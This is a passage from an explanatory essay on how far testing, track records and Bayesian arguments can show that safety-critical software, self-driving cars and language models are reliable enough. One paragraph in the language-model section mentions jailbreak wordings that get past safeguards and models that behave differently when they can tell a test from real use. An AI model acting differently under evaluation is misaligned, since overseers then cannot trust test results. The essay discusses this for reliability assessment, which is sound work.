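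With these starting beliefs, reaching a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below r also takes 3/r hours, so the choice of statistical method makes little difference here. An observer with good reasons to trust the design could start with more confidence and require less testing, but most of the final confidence would then come from those reasons rather than the test.

### Life tests, and systems that can be tested fast

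Butler and Finelli asked how long testers would wait to see a failure. Their flight computer is allowed to fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion, so its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that manufacturers can rarely afford to test more than ten computers of this kind. Even if testing produced a single failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be nearly four times higher than the estimate or forty times lower.

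There is one way out, for systems that act rarely and can be tested fast. A computer that steers an aircraft handles ten inputs a second, so testers have to match an enormous number of inputs for each hour of flight. A computer that receives one input a month handles very few, and if a test takes a tenth of a second, the testers can get through centuries of service in a few hours. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait for the first failure at the same level of reliability:

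| Inputs in service | Expected test time at 0.1 seconds per input |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They consider the lower rows optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone also has to check whether each answer was right. They also point out that the engineer cannot choose the input rate, since an aircraft needs steering many times a second.

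The exception covers some important equipment, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which may act less than once a year. The target for such a system is often one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99 percent confidence takes 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. If each lasts ten minutes, one test rig needs 319 days and ten rigs need about a month. It is therefore practical to demonstrate the target before this kind of system enters service, which is claim B.

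### Tests that resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input or situation arises in service, and testers have to choose inputs at those frequencies.

Suppose a train's braking software fails on every steep hill. On a lowland railway, one braking demand in 100,000 comes on such a hill, so the software has a 74 percent chance of handling 30,000 demands without a failure. If it does, the railway could claim less than one failure in 10,000 demands, and the claim would be true on that line. On a mountain railway, where one demand in 20 comes on a steep hill, the same software would fail on one demand in 20.

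Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record: "Not merely similar; but identical." This is stricter than the mathematics requires. If no situation is more than twice as common on the new line as on the old one, the probability of failure can at most double, because each situation's contribution can at most double. The danger comes from situations that were very rare or absent before. In Ladkin and Littlewood's example, some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If the combination never occurred in the old application but occurs now and then in the new one, the software will fail repeatedly despite its clean record, and the buyer may not know that the mode exists.

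What counts as an input is not always obvious either. In another of their examples, the developer of some moderately critical software assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

The testers must also recognise every failure. If they notice only half of them, a clean record has to be twice as long to support the same claim. The problem is worse when the same misunderstanding affects both the program and the test. If the people who check the braking controller also use the formula for level track to calculate the expected answer, they will never notice that the controller brakes too late on hills, however many hills they test.

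Another condition is that earlier runs do not affect later ones. Many nuclear protection systems meet this condition because they return to the same initial state after each use, but operating systems usually do not. The Linux kernel, for example, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup to help generate random numbers. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client who has logs of about 10⁸ hours without a failure and wants to claim SIL 3 for an operating system. That number of hours is, by itself, more than enough. But they argue that everything the system receives between startup and shutdown counts as a single input, and they do not see how the client could show that future inputs will have the same distribution as those very long sequences.

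### What a software update does to the record

A record of operation without failure is evidence only for the version of the program that produced it. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* does not count hours from earlier versions as evidence. Under this rule, every update resets the count to zero, so a company that updates its software every month never has more than a month of evidence.

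Whether the rule is too strict depends on the target. Suppose one update in 1,000 introduces a fault that causes a dangerous failure every 10,000 hours. On average, an update then adds

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻⁷ failures per hour

If an average update adds 10⁻⁷ to a system's probability of failure, the record from before the update is still good evidence for a target of 10⁻⁵, because the added risk is 1 percent of what the target allows. For a target of 10⁻⁹, the added risk is a hundred times the allowance, and the old record is worth very little unless the developers can show that this particular update was much safer than average.

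In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) suggest a case in which a self-driving car's past record might still be evidence of its safety after software updates. The car may have a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings it to a safe stop, which engineers leave unchanged while they retrain the rest. If this subsystem prevents most accidents, the car's overall accident rate may stay roughly constant. They offer this only as a first approximation, because retrained software makes different mistakes and the subsystem may be worse at catching the new ones.

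Developers can also ask whether the car improves from one version to the next. Zhao and colleagues applied growth models to 51 months of data on how often human test drivers took over from Waymo's software. They warn that fewer takeovers do not necessarily mean the car is safer. As the software gets better, drivers trust it more and pay less attention, so they may fail to take over when they should.

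### From 1.4 million miles to 271 million

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by this rate gives about 275 million, the number of miles a company's cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

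Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, cited 1.4 million test miles when Congress held hearings on such cars. Driving 1.4 million miles without a death rules out only a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers or higher, according to the zero-failure formula.

Small trials today have the same problem. Thirty self-driving vehicles in Singapore covered 189,300 kilometres (about 118,000 miles) in the first nine months of 2026 without an accident that hurt anyone, according to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads*. Human drivers in the American cities where Waymo operates have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have a 64 percent chance of covering the same distance without one. The Singapore record would therefore be unsurprising from ordinary human drivers, or even from somewhat worse ones.

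Waymo now has a far longer record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, according to its safety page. The page compares the cars with human drivers on the same kinds of streets and includes crashes that the Waymo car did not cause.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
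| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo calculates its own safety figures using methods from papers in peer-reviewed journals, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles, according to the company's summary. That paper found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

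The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison, using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Counting only crashes that a driver would normally report to the police, Waymo's cars had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to the company's own estimate. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could study only Waymo, because other companies do not have to publish their driverless mileage.

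### Injuries, deaths and freeways

This evidence is close to conclusive for injuries. Waymo's rates imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The human figure includes a correction for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have had 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

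The comparison is with the average for human drivers, including those who are drunk or drowsy, so it does not show that the cars are safer than a careful driver in a new car. Waymo also acknowledges that the human figures do not account for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and that the cities get little or no snow.

Serious injuries are rarer. The published percentages imply about three Waymo crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, against 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Luck matters with a count that small, but even if the cars would normally have had nine such crashes, their rate would be about 85 percent below the human one.

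The 271 million miles Waymo has driven are not enough to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and does not yet have enough miles to separate out fatal crashes. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo has had between zero and three fatal crashes, so its death rate could be far lower or about the same. A far lower rate seems much more likely, since the rates would be similar only if nearly every serious Waymo crash had killed someone. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

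Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would take a little over 42 more years to reach Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles, or less if the fleet keeps growing. They argued that companies could not demonstrate safety by test driving before putting the cars into service, and so far they have been right. Most of Waymo's 271 million miles came from a taxi service that was already carrying the public.

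Software updates are much less of a problem for the evidence on injuries than for the evidence on deaths. In one month at the same pace, human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes and Waymo about 11, so a month is enough to show whether a new version still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But a month without a death would rule out only death rates at least 16 times the human rate.

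Even a very long record covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and when its cars began to use them, they had a new kind of incident, involving closed lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists eight of these between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision, but California's motor vehicle department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Nobody could have predicted these incidents from the figures for city streets, because that operational profile did not include closed freeway lanes.

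### Simulated miles and chosen dangers

On most miles nothing happens that could reveal a fault, so engineers can save a great deal of time by testing only the dangerous moments. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close once in a million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car crashes in fewer than one in 1,000 of these cut-ins, testers need 3,000 of them without a crash. This limits crashes from cut-ins to

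1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10⁻⁹ per mile

Ordinary driving would take three billion miles to show the same. A simulator might need an afternoon.

The 3,000 cut-ins have to vary in speed, distance and weather as real ones do, since repeating one cut-in 3,000 times is only one test. The testers can also concentrate on the worst cases if they correct for it afterwards. If icy roads make up 1 percent of real cut-ins but half of the simulated ones, each crash on ice should count as one fiftieth of a crash. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated cars to make dangerous moves at critical moments, and reported that this made safety tests of a self-driving car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

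Such gains are real, but the final figure depends on the assumptions behind it. The full crash rate is a sum over every kind of situation, where each term is the situation's frequency times the chance of a crash in it. If cut-ins are ten times as common as the testers assumed, the true limit is ten times higher. The simulator must also reproduce what the car's sensors would register, including glare and dirt on the lens. The sum must also include situations that nobody thought to simulate. If one of these occurs once in 100 million miles and the car crashes in a tenth of them, it adds another 10⁻⁹ crashes per mile, which more simulation of the other situations would not reveal. Waymo had driven 15 billion miles in simulation by 2020, yet in 2025 it sent out the update that led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

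A simulator's assumptions matter when a company uses it to claim a numerical level of reliability, but they matter little for finding faults. A simulated crash that exposes a real mistake is useful even if nobody knows how often the situation occurs.

### Small test sets and billions of requests

Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose they test a model on 1,000 requests and it never gives a dangerous answer. The zero-failure formula then gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the rate of dangerous answers. If the public sends a billion similar requests a day, up to three million of the answers could be dangerous.

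The developers would need three billion tests without a failure to show that the model would give fewer than one dangerous answer a day. At a tenth of a cent each, these tests would cost $3 million, which a large company can afford. Checking the answers is harder. If an automatic checker raises a false alarm on one answer in 10,000, people have to read 300,000 answers. If it misses some kinds of dangerous answer, the model's record will show fewer failures than there were.

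Language models generate text partly at random, and developers can often calculate how likely a model was to give a particular answer, even if it never gave it. This is an advantage over braking controllers. Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues used such calculations in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to forecast rare behaviour from small samples. For each request in a test set, they estimated the probability of a harmful response, which might be one in a million for one request and one in a trillion for another. They then examined how the highest of these probabilities grew with the size of the set.

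With the highest probability of the harmful response to any one request written as 10⁻ˣ, the exponent x shrank roughly as a power of the number of requests. In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 requests might have a one in 10⁸ chance of producing the harmful response, and the most dangerous of 10,000 a one in 10⁴ chance. The hundredfold increase in requests halves x from 8 to 4. Another hundredfold increase, to a million requests, would halve x again to 2, so the forecast is a one in 100 chance. A test that only counted harmful responses would probably have found none among the first 10,000.

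Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples and could predict behaviour, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. That is a big improvement on counting failures, but forecasting from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Beyond the range they checked, the forecast depends on the pattern continuing, as with the growth curves for debugging.

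Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from very small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The outputs occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and the methods used far fewer samples than it would take to see one. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the search, worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal calculations. Both worked better than counting how often the output appeared in the samples. Nobody has yet shown that importance sampling or extrapolation gives accurate estimates for models of the size that companies sell.

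Testing and operation without failure both estimate risk for a stated mix of inputs, and an attacker can quickly change that mix by publishing a wording that gets past a model's safeguards. A model may also behave differently if it can tell a test from real use, in which case even a very large test set would not show how it will behave for users.

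## Evidence that supports claims beyond testing

Testing cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours before a system enters service. But assessors usually know more about a program than its test results. They may know that it is short and simple, that its authors' earlier programs ran for decades without trouble, or that someone has proved parts of it correct. Assessors can quantify this knowledge, but the results are often disappointing, because a small doubt about the evidence can outweigh a very low calculated risk.

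### What a track record is worth

Suppose a company has written flight software for n types of aircraft, always by the same method, and none of the programs caused a catastrophe during its fleet's lifetime. Let p be the unknown probability that the method produces such a program. If every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible before the first project, the probability that the next project also succeeds is the average of pⁿ⁺¹ divided by the average of pⁿ:

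1/(n + 2) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

Pierre-Simon Laplace derived this rule in the eighteenth century. After eight successes it gives 9/10. A system that fails at exactly the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about the same chance of causing no catastrophe in 100 million hours, the lifetime flying of the fleet in the earlier examples.

The eight earlier fleets had to fly 800 million hours to provide this evidence, close to the 900 million that an observer with no other knowledge would want to see from a single program. A track record is in effect a very long test spread over several programs. The company can apply it to a new program only if that program resembles the old ones, but new flight software is usually larger and does more. The record also improves slowly, because the rule puts the chance that the next program fails at 1/(n + 2) after n successful ones. Reducing that chance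 to one in a million would take about a million successful programs.

Assessors rarely have even a short record of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back over twenty years of software standards and found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. Nobody collects figures, for example, on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what they could claim about a system developed using the practices for a particular SIL.

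They also think that standards treat good practice as evidence for the wrong kind of claim. Reviews, code analysis and proofs can find faults or show that there are none, which helps an assessor judge whether a program is free of faults. But these methods do not directly indicate whether a faulty program would fail once in 10⁴ hours or once in 10⁸.

### The least favourable belief

A Bayesian calculation normally starts with the assessor's probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can provide this. An engineer might be able to defend the statement "I am 90 percent sure that this program has no faults", but not a curve that divides the other 10 percent among the failure rates the program might have if it does have faults. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation fills in the rest with the least favourable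 beliefs consistent with those statements.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues used the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* to check reasoning from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software that shuts the reactor down was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. At one stage the argument seemed to be that people were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴, so they could claim the more cautious 10⁻³ and treat it as true.

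Suppose the assessor has a doubt x that the failure probability is below y. In the worst case, the program fails with probability y if the assessor is right and on every demand if the assessor is wrong. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

If an assessor has a doubt of x about the claim that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most y, the worst case is that the system always fails when the claim is wrong. The probability of failure is then x + y − xy, which is always larger than x, however small y is. To justify a figure of 10⁻³ on this basis, the assessor would need to be 99.91 percent confident in 10⁻⁴. If the doubt is 1 percent, the tenfold safety margin adds almost nothing, because the worst-case probability of failure is still above 10⁻².

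A few tests without a failure quickly strengthen the claim, because the first one rules out a program that fails on every demand. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 percent sure that the failure probability is below one in 2,000. Before any tests, the expert can claim only a failure probability of about one in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the claim improves to about one in 1,750.

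At Sizewell, a review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler shutdown system without software could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ because of the quality of the development work and extensive analysis of the program. The tests that supported the figure with high confidence came after they had licensed the reactor.

### Ninety percent sure before the first test

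Now take an assessor who is 90 percent confident that a shutdown program has no faults, and who wants to claim that it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The program handles 10,000 demands without a failure. The least favourable belief about the other 10 percent is that a faulty program would fail just more often than the target allows. If it were much worse, the tests would probably have exposed it. A program that fails on one demand in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of passing, so the assessor's confidence in the claim is now at least

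0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) = 0.96

Without the prior belief, the same tests would give only 63 percent confidence. If the assessor keeps the prior belief but wants to claim 10⁻⁹ instead, the least favourable faulty program is one that fails about once in a billion demands. Such a program has a 99.999 percent chance of passing the tests, so passing them raises the assessor's confidence only from 90 percent to 90.00009 percent.

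The table shows how much failure-free operation assessors with different starting beliefs need to reach 95 percent confidence.

| Initial confidence that there are no faults | Demands needed for 10⁻⁴ per demand | Hours needed for 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75,400 | 7.5 billion |
| 10% | 51,400 | 5.1 billion |
| 50% | 29,400 | 2.9 billion |
| 90% | 7,500 | 750 million |

An assessor who starts with strong confidence instead of deep scepticism needs only a tenth of the testing. That saving is valuable for a reactor's shutdown system, where it could turn months of tests into weeks, but an airliner would still need 750 million hours. An assessor who starts 95 percent confident needs no tests, but then the whole claim comes from that initial belief.

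The method's result is conservative only for the claim it was set up to check. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a different claim, or a different model of how failures occur, has a different least favourable belief. If our assessor wants to claim that the program has no faults, the least favourable belief is that any fault causes failures too rarely for feasible testing to reveal it. Confidence then stays at 90 percent however many tests the program passes.

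### A program that might be perfect

A 90 percent chance that a program has no faults is useful even if testing can't raise it. A program without faults never fails, so this program has at least a 90 percent chance of running its whole life without a failure, whether that is a thousand hours or a trillion. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines *perfection* as never failing in a specific operating environment. The braking software that doesn't account for slopes could therefore be perfect on a railway with no slopes.

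Someone who works only with failure probabilities can miss this advantage. After 10,000 failure-free demands, our assessor can show that the chance of a failure on the next demand is at most about four in a million. Bishop and colleagues warn against treating that bound as the program's true failure probability, which would give the program only a 2 percent chance of surviving a million demands. The correct figure is at least 90 percent, because the program can fail only if it has a fault.

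The aviation limit gives one system in a fleet of airliners about the same chance, but it also limits how often the system fails. A system known to fail at 10⁻⁹ per hour will probably cause at most one catastrophe. A claim of probable perfection sets no such limit if the program turns out to be faulty, and a bad one might fail every week. An airliner also has many critical systems. If it has 100, each with an independent 90 percent chance of perfection, the chance that all are perfect is about one in 40,000. For the whole aircraft to have a 90 percent chance, each system would need about 99.9 percent.

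Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable claiming that a simple, carefully verified program may be perfect than claiming that a program too complex to be perfect almost never fails. This seems correct for a small shutdown program or the kernel seL4, but it offers little help with classifiers that recognise pedestrians in camera images, because even the best ones make mistakes. In their 2026 paper on self-driving cars, Salako and Muhammad therefore assume that such a classifier has some minimum failure probability above zero.

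### A tested channel beside a simple one

Two programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so an engineer cannot just multiply their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found two numbers that can be multiplied. Their system has two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A does a complicated job and presumably has faults, but testers have measured how often it fails. Channel B does only the essentials and is simple enough that it may be perfect.

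The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because whether B contains a fault was settled long before the demand arrived and has no influence on which demand comes next. If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. The true figure is probably lower, because the formula assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) presents the result as a way around the problem of dependent failures between programs.

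The formula treats the two probabilities as known. An assessor only has estimates of them, and one mistake can spoil both. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the specification behind both channels is wrong. If it is right, the figures above apply. If it is wrong, A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B is certainly imperfect. The average over the two cases is

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

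which is eleven times the original result. Averaging each channel's figure first and then multiplying gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times too low. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for this dependence with just three estimates. These amount to one for each channel and one for the doubt they share.

Their basic formula also covers only failures to act. If B stops a train without cause, A cannot undo it, so multiplying the probabilities does not reduce the chance of a false stop. They analyse this kind of failure separately, for aircraft in which one channel monitors the other.

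Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the idea to computers that must finish each calculation before a deadline. Channel A uses the full speed of a modern processor, and its engineers estimate the longest running time from measurements. Channel B contains only the critical code and avoids most of the processor's advanced features. Its engineers use a model of the code and hardware to calculate an upper limit on the running time. This limit can be much higher than any time they would measure, so reserving enough time for it wastes processing power, but it makes the claim that B will never miss a deadline believable. If A misses one deadline in 1,000 hours and there is a 1 percent chance that the claim about B is wrong, both channels miss the same deadline at most once in 100,000 hours.

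Burns and Littlewood argue that doubts about the two channels are largely independent here, because one figure comes from measurement and the other from analysis. That is plausible for timing, but they have to assume that the deadlines are correct. If an aircraft needs a response in 20 milliseconds and the specification allows 50, the aircraft can be lost even when both channels meet every deadline.

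The gain from pairing channels is also limited. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of a new reactor planned for Britain was required to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a limit a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. If channel A fails on one demand in 10,000, the chance that channel B is imperfect would have to be below one in 100,000. By Laplace's rule, a development record would need about 100,000 successes to support that. A chance of one in 10 or one in 100 is easier to defend, so a possibly perfect channel can realistically improve the claim by a factor of 10 or 100.

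### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

If nobody can show before a system enters service that it is safe enough for full use, its owner might start with a few units and add more as they operate safely. In 2022, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini proposed a formal version of this approach for self-driving cars, which they called "bootstrapping" confidence. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, past safe operation sets a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period, and that bound determines how much exposure the owner may add.

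The table gives two assessors' worst-case risk for the next stage of a system that has run for some time without a failure. One assessor began with 90 percent confidence that the system had no dangerous faults. The other began with no knowledge and treated every failure rate as equally plausible.

| Length of next stage, compared with all operation so far | Risk of a failure, assessor 90% confident of no faults | Risk of a failure, assessor with no prior knowledge |
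|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 0.4% | 9% |
| Equally long | 2.6% | 50% |
| Ten times as long | 7.3% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 100% |

Small steps are safer but slow. A company that needs to go from a million hours of experience to a billion needs ten stages if each doubles the total, or about 73 if each increases it by 10%.

Staging mostly limits how many more accidents follow the first one. It does not change how many hours a system runs on average before a hidden fault causes an accident. Suppose a fault causes an accident every 10,000 hours on average, and engineers take a week to understand the first accident and withdraw the vehicles. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would have about six more accidents in that week, while a fleet of ten would probably have none.

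Each stage must also add more of the same kind of use, so a taxi company with a good record on city streets would have to start again on freeways. Researchers have extended the method to systems that have changed, for example through a software update, but those results depend on assumptions about how likely the change was to improve the system.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that some systems could enter service under a less strict requirement at first. They want people to make that choice openly, as a decision about acceptable risk, instead of stretching the technical evidence to fit the original requirement. Early passengers face more risk than later ones, and a regulator can't use the calculation to decide whether that is fair.

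### What the failure log leaves out

Each method so far depends on good records. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper covers the case where a log records that a system failed but not how. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a missed danger).

The missing detail makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails. They then suppose that an assessor has reached 95 percent confidence after about 900 billion correct decisions, and that the next decision is wrong. Starting from beliefs that set a tiny minimum probability for each type of failure, they calculate how many more correct decisions would restore that confidence. An assessor who knows only that there was a failure needs about 10 billion, while one who also knows its type needs about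 10 trillion. If 1,000 cars each made ten such decisions a second nonstop, the first number would take about 12 days and the second about 32 years.

The assessor who knows the type of failure has to wait longer, despite having more information, because the least favourable belief about a good monitor is that it makes almost exclusively one type of mistake. If good monitors hardly ever miss a danger, a missed danger counts heavily against the idea that this monitor is good. An assessor who does not know the type of failure cannot take this into account. If the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor might be incapable of missing a danger, one missed danger reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it.

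Both assessors used the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with what they knew, so the one with the coarse log could easily think that the result was safe. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that the log allows, and claiming only the lowest confidence. The size of the gap depends on beliefs that few real assessors would hold, and Salako and Muhammad call their targets and criteria illustrative. Still, recording the type of every failure takes little effort compared with 32 years of driving.

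If the monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, however, it may be hard to tell whether there would have been one otherwise. Researchers reconstruct the scene in a simulator, and the answer depends on how they think the other drivers would have reacted.

Salako and Muhammad also relax the assumption that each decision succeeds or fails independently of the one before. If there is some doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rises as successes accumulate and then falls towards zero. A very long run without failure could mean the monitor is good, but it could also mean the car has been in easy conditions that tend to last. At some point, more operation of the same kind makes the second explanation harder to rule out.

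A log should therefore also record the conditions. Suppose a detector misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians in clear weather and 5 percent in heavy rain. In a city where 2 percent of pedestrians appear in heavy rain, it misses 0.2 percent overall, and that figure doesn't show how poorly it performs in heavy rain. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions such as weather and light. When they tried this on a modern object detector, they found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. Each separate estimate rests on less data than the overall rate does, but the overall rate included no more data from those conditions.

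### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, discusses how to treat risks calculated to be extremely small. Its main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had argued that it had practically no chance of creating something that would destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that such a calculation gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound, though they did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

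Suppose an argument concludes that a system fails at a rate r, there is a probability f that the argument is flawed, and the failure rate would be R if it were. The rate to expect is

(1 − f) × r + f × R

With r = 10⁻⁹ per hour, f = 1/1,000 and R = 10⁻³, the first term is about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻⁶, so the total is about a thousand times the calculated rate. If the engineers spend another year on the analysis and reduce r to 10⁻¹², the total falls by 0.1 percent, but if they use the year to halve f, the chance of a flaw, it falls by half.

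A flaw can lie in an assumption that everyone shares. In 1954, the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. Checking their arithmetic again would not have revealed the error, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb was inert. It took part in the reaction, and the explosion reached 15 megatons.

Nobody knows f for a typical safety argument. Ladkin says that he and his colleagues always find mistakes in arguments for very low accident rates, so he would presumably put f far above one in 1,000. But many mistakes don't change the conclusion, and a flawed argument doesn't make a system dangerous. So R should be the failure rate one would expect without the argument, which may be quite low for a well-made system.

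Even a test far too short to establish 10⁻⁹ by itself can limit R. If the system has already run for t hours without a failure, the worst value R can have is 1/t, by the same reasoning as in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on hidden faults. The second term is then at most about f/(e × t). If f is one in 1,000, this limit falls to 10⁻⁹ after 368,000 hours, which 1,000 units could complete in 15 days. A strong argument and a modest test, neither of which would be enough alone, can therefore support an expected failure rate close to 10⁻⁹ for the next hour of operation.

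This works only if the doubt really is as small as one in 1,000 and the tests don't share any mistake in the argument. They would share one if, for example, everyone had used the braking formula for level track.

### Writing down the doubts

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from an overall claim, such as "this controller will allow no more than one overrun in twenty years", and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Many regulators require a safety case for nuclear plants, railways or military aircraft.

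In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in such work. In their own method, Assurance 2.0, authors attach *defeaters* to the argument, each stating a reason a claim might be false. A defeater for the train controller might be "the testers calculated the expected braking distances with the developers' formula". The authors could refute it by showing that the testers measured real trains on real hills. Before the case is complete, they must refute every defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the authors dealt with it.

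The method also separates what a test measured from what people want to conclude. Moving from the measurement "we ran these tests and found no errors" to the conclusion "the program contains no code that can never run" needs its own justification. Authors must then ask whether the same evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false. If testers used the wrong formula, a clean result would be just as likely either way, so it should not increase anyone's confidence in the claim.

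After Sizewell B, an official study group discussed whether regulators should require operators to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", alongside the existing British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. The idea had not become a formal requirement when Bishop and colleagues wrote their paper, but British nuclear regulators did begin to ask for a thorough check of the finished software by a team independent of the supplier. Such a team can reduce the chance of a flaw if its members don't share the supplier's assumptions.

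Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe. Defeaters partly address this, but authors can write down only the doubts they think of, and they may judge their own argument less strictly than a stranger would.

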